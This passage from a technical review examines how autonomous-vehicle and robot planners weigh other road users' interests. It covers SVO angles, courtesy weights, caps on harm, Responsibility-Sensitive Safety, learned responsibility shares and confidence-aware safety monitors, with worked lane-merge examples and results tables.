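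They tested this on the 92 recorded merges from a congested on-ramp on US Highway 101. The table shows the average squared error in predicted relative position, scaled so that the baseline's error is 1.

| How the model represents drivers | Error |
|---|---|
| Others are obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Selfish players who react to one another | 0.947 |
| Players with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
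| Players whose angles the model re-estimates as they drive | 0.753 |

The paper reports a 25% improvement, but about 5 points of that come from modeling drivers as players in a game. Compared with selfish players, the changing angle reduced the error by about 20%, which is still a large gain for one extra number per driver.

The SVO angle may not measure concern for others. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in detail, the driver already on the highway looked egoistic two seconds in, when she left too small a gap. By five seconds, she had dropped back and looked more prosocial. Once the other car was in, she closed the gap and looked egoistic again. Psychologists treat SVO as a fairly stable trait, which would not change twice in a few seconds. The error table also suggests that the angle measures something less stable, because an angle that could change during the merge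 gave lower errors than the best fixed angle, even when the fixed angle was chosen separately for each merge.

A parameter that the software can adjust from moment to moment will compensate for errors in the rest of the model. If the driver didn't notice the merging car at first, the model will classify her as egoistic until she reacts. If she drops back because she dislikes having someone alongside, it will classify her as prosocial. A good test would let some other parameter vary over time instead, such as her preferred speed, and compare the errors. The recordings also don't show what these drivers would have chosen in a psychologist's experiment, so they can't confirm that the two angles measure the same thing.

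Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were significantly more competitive than the others (p < 0.002). This could reflect their situation more than their attitude. A driver whose lane is about to end has a lot to lose by waiting, and if the learned cost function understates that urgency, the estimated angle can be more competitive to compensate.

Khakpour and colleagues' results point to a similar reading, because their selfish game did slightly better than minimising the total cost, which is what players at a fixed 45 degrees would do. The two studies are compatible, since Schwarting and colleagues gain accuracy by letting the angle vary between drivers and over time. But together they don't support predicting that drivers in general are prosocial. In the experiments that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial when they divide rewards, and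 about 40% are individualistic.

### Kindness or a preference for space?

Li and colleagues try to separate a driver's orientation from her personal goals. In their model, each driver gives some weight to keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, to saving time and to avoiding effort, and also belongs to one of the four SVO categories. The planner starts by treating every combination as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities:

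P(category, goals | everything seen so far) ∝ P(her latest movement | category, goals) · P(category, goals | everything seen before)

In one of their simulations, all four drivers on the highway were egoistic, but one wanted more distance from the car ahead and changed lanes to get it. This opened a gap, and the robot car merged into it. A planner that estimated only the SVO angle might well have wrongly inferred that this driver was altruistic and predicted that they would make room again.

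After one second, the planner ranked the true description of each of the three drivers nearest the robot among the most probable. Several other descriptions were about as likely, since many combinations of category and goals lead to the same movement. The same problem arises in the lane merge, where a robot that cuts in close could have any angle from −90 to 22 degrees, so someone watching it would learn little about where in that range its angle falls.

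The estimate also tends to arrive late. Schwarting and colleagues simulated a merge beside a driver whose true angle was 80 degrees. While the cars had little effect on each other, the estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain. It converged quickly once the robot neared the end of its lane and the two began to interact, then drifted from the true value again after the merge. A planner therefore has a good estimate of how considerate a driver is only when it is already relying on her.

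Li and colleagues tested their planner by placing a virtual car in 75 merges recorded on German highways, and it merged without a collision every time. The surrounding vehicles were replayed from the recordings, so they had already made way for the human who merged there and could not respond to the virtual car. The test shows that the planner can find a gap in real traffic, but gives little evidence about whether it correctly estimates drivers' orientations. In a follow-up, *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023), the same researchers trained a neural network to imitate the driver model, because computing the model's predictions directly was too slow for use on the road. The network is faster but keeps the model's assumptions about what drivers want.

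### A selfish robot can exploit a considerate driver

A robot can predict a driver's social value orientation (SVO) without giving weight to her outcome in its own decisions. In Li and colleagues' planner, SVO appears only in the model of other drivers. The robot's own reward is based on avoiding collisions and merging quickly, although they suggest that designers could add other drivers' travel time.

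In the lane merge, a selfish robot that knows the driver's orientation will treat a considerate driver worse than a competitive one. If the robot cuts in close, a prosocial driver brakes, because the total cost is 7 if she brakes and 50 if she doesn't. A competitive driver holds her speed whatever the robot does. The robot therefore cuts off the prosocial driver, whose cost is 6, and leaves the competitive driver a wide gap, so her cost is only 1. In Schwarting and colleagues' simulation of a left turn across oncoming traffic, the robot similarly waits for two egoistic cars to pass, then turns in front of an altruistic one, which slows down for it. Human drivers rely on each other's patience too, and in heavy traffic the robot might never turn if it didn't. But a fleet of such cars would always put the burden on the most patient drivers.

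The competitive driver in the lane merge holds her speed because her negative weight on the robot's cost turns its loss into her gain. If she doesn't brake for a close cut-in, a collision is probable, with a cost of 20 to her and 30 to the robot. Counting the robot's loss as a gain makes this better for her than braking. The formula predicts this for any angle below about −26 degrees. The prediction is strange, because real drivers who race for a gap want to get there first and dread a crash.

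Li and colleagues' model has a version of the same flaw. A collision reduces both parties' rewards to zero, so under the formula a competitive driver who expects to do worse than the other car would prefer to hit it. A designer can avoid this by leaving collisions out of the weighted sum and forbidding them separately, and Schwarting and colleagues' solver imposes safety constraints of this kind. Altruistic robots need such constraints too, because a robot at 90 degrees gives no weight to its own outcome, including its passenger's safety.

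### Choosing the robot's own angle

Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a designer might want to make a robot prosocial. They also let the user set the angle, or let it change with the situation, "such as becoming more competitive during merging". They define socially compliant driving as driving that others can predict, so a robot that competes while merging is compliant because people expect merging drivers to compete.

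Predictability is valuable. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of Californian incidents in which human drivers had rear-ended the autonomous car in 57% of crashes, in many cases because it did something they did not anticipate. But a predictable robot can still leave everyone around it worse off. A competitive robot goes further than a selfish one, because it will accept a loss to inflict a bigger one on somebody else. At −45 degrees, it would give up 1 to make the driver lose 2. There seems to be little reason to build that into a car, even if some people drive that way. If merging drivers look competitive only because their lane is ending, a designer could give the robot a realistic penalty for running out of road without changing the weight it gives to other people's outcomes.

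### Training cars to be altruistic

Planners can also learn considerate behaviour through *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries many actions in simulation and comes to favour those that earn more reward. The designer puts the SVO formula into the reward but doesn't have to specify how people respond, because the software learns that from experience.

Poots trained a merging car this way at three angles, in traffic where only some drivers yielded. He then tested each version on 100 simulated merges. A "conflict" here means that at least one vehicle braked hard.

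| | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicts | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Average speed when merging (m/s) | 21.4 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Merges far from the centre of the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |

The selfish car often merged in front of faster traffic. The altruistic car tended to misjudge the vehicle ahead and had to brake hard in four of its seven conflicts. Poots concludes that the prosocial setting combines the advantages of both.

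The comparison with the selfish car is fairly persuasive, but the difference between two conflicts and seven could easily be chance in samples of 100. Some other figures suggest that the cars had not fully learned the behaviour their rewards encouraged. The altruistic car's reward included a penalty for merging away from the centre of a gap, yet it was off-centre six times as often as the prosocial one, possibly because the reward did not apply this penalty in large gaps. The selfish car was the slowest, even though its reward favoured speed.

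Toghi and colleagues studied groups of altruistic cars on a simulated highway with four autonomous cars and twenty human drivers. They modeled the human drivers with standard formulas for following other cars and changing lanes. Another vehicle had to merge from a ramp and would hit a barrier if it failed. The autonomous cars shared what they could see but not what they planned to do. The researchers divided concern for others into "cooperation" with other autonomous cars and "sympathy" for human drivers.

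When the autonomous cars were selfish or cared only about each other, human drivers failed to merge most of the time. When the cars cared about both each other and the human drivers, merges failed in 12.2% of runs. In one run, a car slowed down, changed lanes to open a space for the merging driver, and then changed lanes again to get past the traffic that now blocked it. On average, autonomous cars and human drivers both travelled further when the autonomous cars cared about both groups than when they were selfish, partly because the traffic behind could bunch up and spread out again.

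Toghi and colleagues designed their merging scene so that no car could make the merge possible alone. When only one of the autonomous cars was altruistic, merges failed in 74.4% of runs. Because of that design, the result doesn't show that merging generally requires several altruistic cars, and on a real ramp one driver who slows down is often enough.

They then trained cars at many angles and looked for the one with the fewest crashes and failed merges. The best angle was between selfish and selfless. This is weaker evidence about concern for others than it seems, because the reward included a bonus for a successful merge that counted only through the part of the reward covering others. By their own account, this bonus dominated the training, so increasing the angle mostly increased the bonus. Crashes and failed merges also overlap almost completely as measures, since a failed merge ended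 in a crash.

Altruistic cars may still impose on people. Toghi and colleagues sketch a scenario in which two autonomous cars move into formation to slow one human driver so that another can reach an exit. This may well be worth doing, but the slowed driver loses time for someone else's benefit and has no say in it.

More recent work suggests that small angles can be enough when many cars learn at once. In Psarou and colleagues' 2026 simulation of city traffic, a weight of 0.1 (about 6 degrees) helped human drivers, and a weight of 0.2 (about 11 degrees) slowed traffic as a whole. These angles are not directly comparable with those for a single merge, because Psarou and colleagues added up the delay to every other vehicle.

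### Does more concern always help?

If both parties are at exactly 45 degrees and their costs are comparable, they minimise the same total cost. The pair of actions with the lowest total is an equilibrium because neither party can improve on it. In the lane merge, two prosocial players have only one pure equilibrium, in which the robot makes room and the driver holds her speed, so they no longer conflict over who gives way.

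Beyond 45 degrees, each party starts to neglect costs that nobody else is looking after. The small braking problem shows the effect. With a for how far the robot moves in and b for how much she brakes, the robot's cost is (2 − a)² + 2(a − b)² and hers is (a − b)² + b². If they are equal players with the same angle, setting the slope of each party's weighted cost to zero gives

a = 4(1 + tan φ) / (4 + 3 tan φ)

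b = 2(1 + 2 tan φ) / (4 + 3 tan φ)

| Angle of both parties | a | b | Robot's cost | Her cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 45° | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.898 | 0.816 | 1.714 |
| Just under 90° | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 1.78 | 2.22 |

Above about 83 degrees, the two are worse off in total than if both were selfish. She brakes much too hard for the robot's sake, while the robot gives almost no weight to getting into the lane. At exactly 90 degrees, each party's only aim is to match the other's movement, so any pair with a = b is an equilibrium and the game has no unique solution.

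If the robot leads and only the robot is considerate, as in the courtesy section, it moves in by 4/(3 + tan φ). The total cost falls from 2.22 when φ is 0 degrees to 2 at 45 degrees, then rises towards 4 as φ approaches 90 degrees and the robot stops trying to merge. Past about 72 degrees, the total is higher than it would be with a selfish robot.

Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, found a more extreme failure in quadratic games, where the costs contain only squares, products and simple multiples of the parties' actions, as in the braking problem. They proved that the equilibrium stays bounded in some of these games as the angles change. In others, it goes to infinity at particular angles between 0 and 90 degrees, the range in which both parties are trying to help each other.

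A simple example shows how this can happen. The robot would like to be one metre to the right of a line and the driver one metre to the left, and both like to have space between them. If x and y are their positions, the robot's cost is (x − 1)² − ¼(x − y)² and hers is (y + 1)² − ¼(x − y)². When both have the angle φ, the equilibrium puts each of them

2 / (1 − tan φ)

metres from the line. Selfish parties stay 2 metres from it. At 27 degrees the distance is 4 metres, at 42 degrees it is 20, and at 45 degrees there is no equilibrium at all. Each of them is now moving away partly for the other's sake. For every metre that she moves to the left, the robot's best position is a metre further to the right, and she then has the same reason to move again. At slightly higher angles, the formula gives a negative distance, which means that the two have swapped sides.

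Calderone and Oishi found the same behaviour when they simulated two agents whose paths crossed. The simulation penalised each agent for effort, for leaving its intended path and for being close to the other. With both angles at 22.5 degrees, the agents followed paths close to those of selfish agents. The solution diverged at two higher angles, which work out at about 38 and 57 degrees, on either side of the prosocial angle. Near those two angles, the agents moved erratically.

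The trouble comes partly from the form of the costs. A quadratic reward for keeping apart grows without limit, whereas the penalty for closeness in Sun and colleagues' cost function fades with distance. Real cars also have lanes to stay in, so we should not expect considerate cars to drive off the road. Calderone and Oishi warn that a designer who increases a robot's concern in small steps could land on a dangerous angle by accident, because these angles are hard to spot without analysing the particular game. A planner that keeps re-estimating the other driver's angle could also pass through one in the middle of a merge.

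## Setting limits on what the robot may impose

A courtesy weight or an SVO angle puts a price on harm to other people, and a robot with enough to gain will pay it. The designer can instead set a limit that the robot may not exceed, whatever it would gain:

minimise C_R subject to C_H − C_H^ref ≤ κ

Here κ is the *cap*, the most that the robot may add to the driver's cost above the reference case.

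### Caps compared with prices

If the reference case is the road without the robot, cutting in close adds 6 to the driver's cost, leaving a wide gap adds 1, and the robot's other two options add nothing. Under a cap of 1, the robot leaves a wide gap, because that has the lowest cost to the robot of the options the cap allows. If the cap is at least 0 but below 1, it merges behind her.

A courtesy weight λ of 1 also produces the wide gap. But suppose we multiply the robot's own costs by ten, as if its passenger were in a great hurry.

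| Robot's action | Robot's own cost | Added to her cost | Total at λ = 1 | Within a cap of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 10 | 6 | **16** | No |
| Cut in with a wide gap | 30 | 1 | 31 | Yes |
| Merge behind | 50 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| Make room | 60 | 0 | 60 | Yes |

With the price, the robot now cuts in close. Under the cap, it still leaves a wide gap.

Whether this is an advantage depends on how urgent the journey is. A passenger on the way to hospital may have a good reason to make a stranger brake, and the cap doesn't account for it. But the stranger can't check the urgency, and a company that writes its own robot's cost function has an incentive to exaggerate it. Exaggerating achieves nothing under a cap, because multiplying C_R by any positive number leaves the robot's choice unchanged. The designer still has to decide how much braking is acceptable, but no longer has to weigh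 a stranger's hard braking against a passenger's lost seconds.

The *Lagrange multiplier* connects the two methods. It is the rate at which the robot's cost would fall if the designer loosened the cap slightly. In the small braking problem, where the robot moves a distance a into her lane and leads, her cost comes to a²/2. A cap therefore stops the robot at a = √(2κ), provided that κ is below the 0.89 that a selfish robot would impose. With a courtesy weight, the robot stopped at a = 4/(3 + λ). The two rules produce the same behaviour when

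λ = 4/√(2κ) − 3

and this λ is the multiplier. A cap of 0.5 matches a courtesy weight of 1, and a cap of 0.22 matches a weight of 3. If we multiply the robot's costs by ten, a robot with a fixed weight of 1 moves in from 1 to 1.29. The capped robot stays at 1, and the multiplier rises from 1 to 10. A cap therefore acts like a price that goes up whenever the robot has more to gain.

The reference case matters more under a cap because it moves the limit itself, whereas under a penalty it affected the robot's choice only through the cut-off at zero. If the reference is a wholly helpful robot, the driver's reference cost is −3, and a cap of 1 forces the robot to make room.

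A cap also gives the robot no reason to do less harm than the cap allows. Suppose the robot could leave a medium gap, at a cost of 2.5 to itself and 3 to her. No courtesy weight λ would make it choose this gap, which beats the close cut-in only if λ is above 0.5 and beats the wide gap only if λ is below 0.25. Under a cap of 3, though, the robot chooses the medium gap, which lowers its own cost by 0.5 compared with the wide gap and raises hers by 2. A designer can prevent this by using both methods, weighting all harm and capping the worst of it.

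### When every option breaks the limit

Suppose the robot's lane is ending, it is too late to stop, and the cars behind the driver have closed up. The robot can only cut in close or leave a wide gap. A cap of 0.5 rules out both options, so the planner cannot return a solution.

The usual remedy is a *slack variable*, ε, which lets the robot exceed the cap at a steep price, ρ:

minimise C_R + ρ · ε subject to C_H − C_H^ref ≤ κ + ε and ε ≥ 0

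The robot now leaves a wide gap, with ε at 0.5. It always does best by setting ε to the amount by which her added cost exceeds the cap, so the softened cap is a courtesy term that starts at κ instead of zero. With all four original options available, the robot stays within the cap of 0.5 only if ρ is above 4. If its passenger is in ten times the hurry, ρ must be above 40.

A strict cap can also forbid a small harm that would prevent a large one. Suppose a child runs into the robot's lane, and the robot can miss the child only by swerving in front of the driver, who would have to brake at a cost of 6. A cap of 1 on the driver's added cost rules out the swerve. If the same cap protects the child, the robot has no permitted action. If the planner weighted the harms instead of capping them, it would compare the two and swerve.

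### Collision limits inside a game

Most planners that use hard limits apply them only to collisions and handle other harms in the cost function. In a game, the limit usually takes the form g(x, u_R, u_H) ≥ 0, where g might be the distance between two cars minus a safety margin. Each party's allowed actions then depend on the other's actions, so game theorists call the solution a *generalised* Nash equilibrium. The limit forbids the cars from touching but does not specify which of them must prevent it.

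The braking problem shows how much this leaves undecided. In that problem, she brakes by b, and a − b measures how much the robot crowds her. Suppose the cars are safe only if a − b is at most 0.25.

| Who keeps the cars apart | a | b | Robot's cost | Her cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, robot leads | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Both, in the equilibrium best for her | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.38 | 0.13 |
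| Both, in the equilibrium best for the robot | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| She does, and the robot leads | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.13 | 3.13 |
| The robot does, even if she never brakes | 0.25 | 0.13 | 3.09 | 0.03 |

When both parties must respect the limit, every value of a from 0.5 to 1.5 gives an equilibrium. If the robot leads, adding the limit makes it more aggressive. It expects her to brake as hard as safety requires, so it moves all the way in and her cost more than triples. A rule against collisions can therefore make a selfish robot impose more on other people if its planner assumes that they obey the rule too.

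The alternative is for the robot to keep clear whatever a person does, but planning for the worst case at every moment leads back to freezing. Lo and colleagues compromise by assuming the worst only at moments critical to the outcome. They define safety as never coming within a set margin of a person while moving faster than a critical speed. In simulations with several kinds of pedestrian, some of which the planner predicted inaccurately, their robot had no collisions. Their definition doesn't limit how close a slow robot may come, so the robot could still block someone's way or crowd them.

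### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, wrote a detailed set of limits for cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted rules they could prove safe, because road testing would take too long. They estimated that showing a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

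Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), interprets the legal duty to take reasonable care. For two cars in the same lane, it requires the rear car to keep at least this distance:

d_min = max(0, v_r · ρ + ½ · a_accel · ρ² + (v_r + ρ · a_accel)² / (2 · a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 · a_max,brake))

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, and v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the front car brakes no harder than a_max,brake. The rear car may accelerate at up to a_accel until it responds, and must then brake at a rate of at least a_min,brake. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

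Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s. The rear car has a response time of one second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² (invented values). The safe distance is then 78 metres. It would be 65 metres if the front car never braked harder than 6 m/s², and 117 metres if the front car could stop dead. Assuming harder braking by the front car covers more emergencies but makes the rear car more cautious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values because they determine what drivers may expect of one another.

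The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works by induction. Before a collision, the distance must become unsafe. The rear car then has its response time before it must brake, and it keeps braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves exactly enough room for this, so no collision can happen in the meantime, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. RSS has a similar rule for sideways movement. RSS compares the robot with one other car at a time and applies the strictest resulting limit, which takes much less computation than solving a game among all of them.

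In the lane merge, the robot would become the front car. It may not close in on the driver sideways unless she would be a safe distance behind it. RSS therefore forbids the close cut-in and permits the wide gap if it is at least d_min.

RSS guarantees that nobody collides only if everyone follows the rules, as *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, explicitly states. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to verify the model, but only for movement along the road, not the sideways part of a merge. When somebody else breaks the rules, RSS requires a car to avoid the accident if it can do so without causing another. The car must still meet its obligations to everyone else, so it may not escape by moving closer to a third car that is already too near, even if the third driver would only have to move over a little. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept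 this restriction because their proof depends on no evasive action causing a second crash.

RSS deliberately does little about harm short of a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered reading "careful" as not affecting other road users, but rejected it because such a car would block traffic. At a junction, they let a car without priority enter as long as the car with priority can still stop in time. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. But a driver with priority may have to brake quite hard for a car that is merely being assertive. In one example from the 2017 paper, a car on a residential street only has to be able to stay 50 centimetres from a person standing in the road, a distance many people would find frightening.

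RSS also does not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, since speeding up could conflict with its duty to the car ahead. The basic rules would probably have allowed the Waymo near the Golden Gate Bridge to stop in its lane if it did not brake too sharply. A car can therefore follow the rules and bear no responsibility for a crash even if it created the danger that led to it.

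### Learning each driver's share

RSS fixes in advance what each car must do. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead learned from recordings how human drivers divide the work of avoiding a collision (*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*).

They start with a safety margin, h. It is the closest that two cars would come over the next second if neither changed speed or direction, minus 0.4 metres. A *control barrier function* keeps h from falling below zero by limiting how fast it may shrink:

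dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α(h) is zero when h is zero and grows with h. If α(h) is h/2, a margin of 4 metres may shrink by 2 metres per second, but a margin of 1 metre by only half a metre per second. Since h depends on both cars, Cosner and colleagues split the condition in two:

robot's effect on dh/dt + ½ · (α(h) + drift) ≥ γ_R

driver's effect on dh/dt + ½ · (α(h) + drift) ≥ γ_H

The drift is how fast h would change if neither party acted. The shares γ_R and γ_H must add up to at least zero, and the party with the larger share has to do more. Adding the two constraints gives the original condition, so the cars stay safe if both parties satisfy theirs.

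We can split the limit in the braking problem the same way. With γ_R at −0.875 and γ_H at 0.875, the robot may move in by up to 1 and she must brake by at least 0.75, which keeps a − b within 0.25. But if she minimises her own cost, she brakes by only 0.5 when the robot moves in by 1, so a − b rises to 0.5 and the guarantee fails.

The researchers learned the shares from recorded driving in Boston. A recording cannot show whether a driver slowed down because she had to or because she wanted to, so they looked for the largest shares consistent with what drivers did. In line with common sense, a car behind another had more responsibility than the car in front, and a car waiting at a junction had to keep out of the way of one already crossing.

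Cosner and colleagues tested the learned limits in 120 ten-second simulations. They made the robot car accelerate more than it normally would, so that the limits would have something to correct.

| Limit on the robot | Recorded human driving that broke the limit | Simulated safety violations | Time off the road | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe whatever others do | 43.99% | 0.833% | 1.48% | 290 |
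| Equal shares | 8.13% | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 |
| Learned shares | 9.51% | 0.833% | 0.54% | 308 |

The learned shares matched the safety of the worst-case limit while letting the car travel about 6% further. The safety result is weak evidence, though, because it rests on one violation against three in 120 simulations. The robot's limits also had slack variables, so the proof did not strictly apply to these tests.

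More worryingly, human drivers did not do their learned share in almost 10% of the held-out recordings. Some of these cases may reflect errors in what the software learned, but the guarantee holds only if everyone always complies.

It is also unclear whether a robot should adopt the shares people use now. If drivers in a city routinely force merging cars to wait, the software will learn to assign merging cars most of the responsibility. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) continues this line of work but treats the shares mainly as an interpretable description of how people behave, which seems safer. Either way, the shares determine who must act to prevent a crash, and don't limit how much discomfort or delay the robot causes when there is no danger of a crash.

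### A budget for the robot's own inconvenience

*Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, by Geldenbott and Leung, also uses a hard limit, but on how much the robot gives up. Their objection to courtesy weights and SVO is that a weight sets no limit on sacrifice, so the robot may end up moving backwards or freezing for other people's benefit. Their *inconvenience budget* is

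[c(plan) − c(ideal plan)] / c(ideal plan) ≤ β

where c measures inconvenience, such as extra distance and changes of speed, and the ideal plan is the best one with nobody else around. In their main simulations β was 0.2, so the robot could accept at most 20% more inconvenience than in its ideal plan. The robot's model of the person includes a budget as well, because they assume that people won't sacrifice too much either. This affects what the robot expects her to do, but it doesn't protect her if the robot is wrong.

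A budget like this can conflict with a cap on harm. Suppose the robot in the lane merge may not accept a cost to itself above 4, so it can either cut in close or leave a wide gap. If the designer also caps the driver's added cost at 0.5, no option satisfies both limits, because the only options that meet the cap cost the robot 5 or 6.

Geldenbott and Leung have the robot signal early so that it and the pedestrian share the effort of avoiding each other. The robot's cost function weights each step of its 2.5-second plan 1.05 times as heavily as the step before, so a turn at the end is penalised about three times as much as an immediate one. The robot therefore turns early. This shows an approaching pedestrian which side it plans to pass on and gives her time to move too. In simulated head-on encounters, the robot and the person shared the effort more equally than they did with several other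 planners, and never came within the one-metre collision radius.

However, this result isn't guaranteed, because the planner can relax its limit on collisions but not its limit on the robot's inconvenience. If the person doesn't move, the planner will accept a predicted collision rather than exceed the inconvenience limit. Geldenbott and Leung suggest adding a separate safety filter, which would have to override that limit.

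The evidence from real people is stronger for the early signals than for the budget. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports two studies, each with 45 people who walked up and down a hallway towards an oncoming robot. People moved more smoothly and found the encounter less demanding when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination. The signals still helped distracted people move smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently reflect this. The paper also measures the robot's share of the avoidance, which is closer than a collision count to what the budget is meant to make fair.

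### Asking for as little as possible

A robot may also need help with its job from a person who has a different one to do. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that limits how much the robot asks of her. The robot and the person take turns acting, and the robot doesn't know her task.

Before the robot and the person start, the planner computes a *strategy template* for each, which is a set of rules that leaves them free to act in many ways. A template can forbid an action, allow it only a finite number of times, or require a party who keeps getting the chance to take one of a group of actions to keep taking one. The person's template contains only rules she must follow for the robot to succeed. If both follow their templates, the robot is certain to complete its task.

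At first, the robot does not tell the person these rules. It chooses at random among the actions its template allows, so if she blocks one approach, it will eventually try another. It asks her to cooperate only when the proportion of times she departs from her template exceeds a threshold, but it always warns her about forbidden actions. In one demonstration, a robot arm needed at least four of nine squares filled, with no two filled squares adjacent, while the person wanted to fill a diagonal. If she kept obstructing it, the robot asked her to remove a particular block.

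Gitelson and colleagues also tested the planner in a cooking game with a simulated person. When the two had the same recipe, the robot never had to ask for anything. When their recipes differed but one soup could satisfy both, frequent requests raised joint success to as much as 95%. When no soup could satisfy both, the robot and the person each got their own soup about half the time with a threshold of 7%. With a higher threshold, the robot tolerated more and the person got their soup more often.

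This guarantee covers only the robot's task. A "forbidden" action is one that would make that task impossible, so it may be harmless or even something the person needs to do. The planner limits how often the robot interrupts her, but not how much its moves delay her. It also assumes that she will eventually do as the robot asks. The simulated cook was programmed to do so, but someone with her own deadline might not.

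## Allowing for people who do not respond as predicted

The courtesy term, the SVO formula and the cap on harm all use the driver's cost after she has responded to the robot. If the planner predicts the wrong response, it also miscalculates the harm.

### The price of a wrong prediction

Suppose the driver in the lane merge fails to see the robot with probability p, and then holds her speed whatever it does. Otherwise she gives her best response, so she brakes for a close cut-in. On average, cutting in close costs the selfish robot

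1 · (1 − p) + 30 · p = 1 + 29p

Leaving a wide gap has a cost of 3 for the robot whether or not she has seen it, so the robot cuts in close whenever p is below 2/29, or about 7%. When p is 5%, cutting in close gives a 5% chance of the worst outcome in the table and an expected cost of 2.45 for the robot and 6.7 for her. A selfish robot will take that risk even if it knows p exactly, so better prediction alone doesn't protect her.

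A courteous robot can make the same choice by mistake. If the planner assumes that she always brakes, it computes a courtesy term of 6 for the close cut-in, when the true average is 6 + 14p. With a courtesy weight of 0.2, the total is 2.2 for cutting in close and 3.2 for leaving the wide gap, so the robot cuts in close. If it allowed for the 5% chance that she has not seen it, the first total would be 3.79 and it would leave the wide gap. Most of that increase comes from the robot's own share of the collision cost, and only 0.14 comes from the courtesy term. With the same assumption that she always brakes, a cap of 6 on her predicted cost also permits the close cut-in, although one time in twenty she would bear a cost of 20.

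### Updating the prediction from what she does

The robot can revise its estimate of p as it watches her, using Bayes' rule as planners do to estimate a driver's SVO angle. Suppose the robot signals and drifts slightly towards her lane. Attentive drivers ease off within half a second 80% of the time, and distracted ones do so 10% of the time for unrelated reasons (invented figures). The robot starts with a 5% probability that she is distracted. If she doesn't ease off, the probability rises to 19%, and the selfish robot switches to the wide gap, which protects her if she is distracted. If she does ease off, the probability falls to 0.7%, and the robot cuts in close with more confidence, so an attentive driver still gets cut off.

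If she still hasn't eased off after another half-second, the same calculation gives 52%. But that treats the two observations as independent, and they may not be. An attentive driver who has decided not to let the robot in will probably stick to that decision, so the second observation adds less evidence than the calculation suggests.

A bigger problem is that Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the hypotheses on the designer's list. If a driver is slowing down because her engine has failed, and the list contains only "attentive" and "distracted", the robot will come to assign a high probability to "attentive".

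### Widening the margin when the model fails

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the rationality index β to detect when no hypothesis about the driver fits. If a driver keeps doing things that are unlikely under the model, a low β (close to random behaviour) becomes the best explanation, and the robot should stop relying on the model.

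The method updates probabilities for six combinations of the driver's role (leading or following) and β (0.1, 1 or 20). In the lane merge, the robot can quickly lose confidence in its predictions. Suppose the three values of β start out equally likely and the robot leaves a wide gap, so the driver's best response is to hold her speed. If she does, the probability that β is 0.1 falls from 33% to 23%. If she brakes instead, it rises to 90%, so one surprising action outweighs several predictable ones.

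The robot uses these probabilities in a *safety monitor*, a program that takes over from the planner when a collision is close to unavoidable. The standard monitor marks a situation as unsafe if the driver could force a collision within the next two seconds despite the robot's best efforts. It allows for anything her car can physically do, which makes it cautious enough to block many ordinary merges. Tian and colleagues narrow the range in four steps:

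1. The robot updates its probabilities from the last two seconds of driving.
2. It predicts how likely each of her possible paths is, averaging over the six combinations.
3. It discards paths with a probability below 0.001.
4. It finds the hardest braking, acceleration and steering in the paths that remain, and guards against everything within those limits.

Over two seconds, a driver who accelerates at 3 m/s² covers 6 metres more than one who holds her speed. If the model rules out acceleration, the robot can merge with 6 metres less space behind it. If β then drops to 0.1, nearly every path becomes plausible again and the monitor adds the 6 metres back.

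Tian and colleagues tested the monitor with three kinds of simulated driver, running 20 encounters for each kind in each setting. The table gives the override rate, the share of time the monitor was in control.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, standard monitor | Roundabout, adaptive monitor | Highway, standard monitor | Highway, adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
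| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Keeps the same controls throughout, as if distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. With drivers who followed the model, the adaptive monitor intervened much less than the standard one, and the robot's reward was 28% higher at the roundabout and 24% higher on the highway. With distracted drivers, the adaptive monitor was almost as cautious as the standard one.

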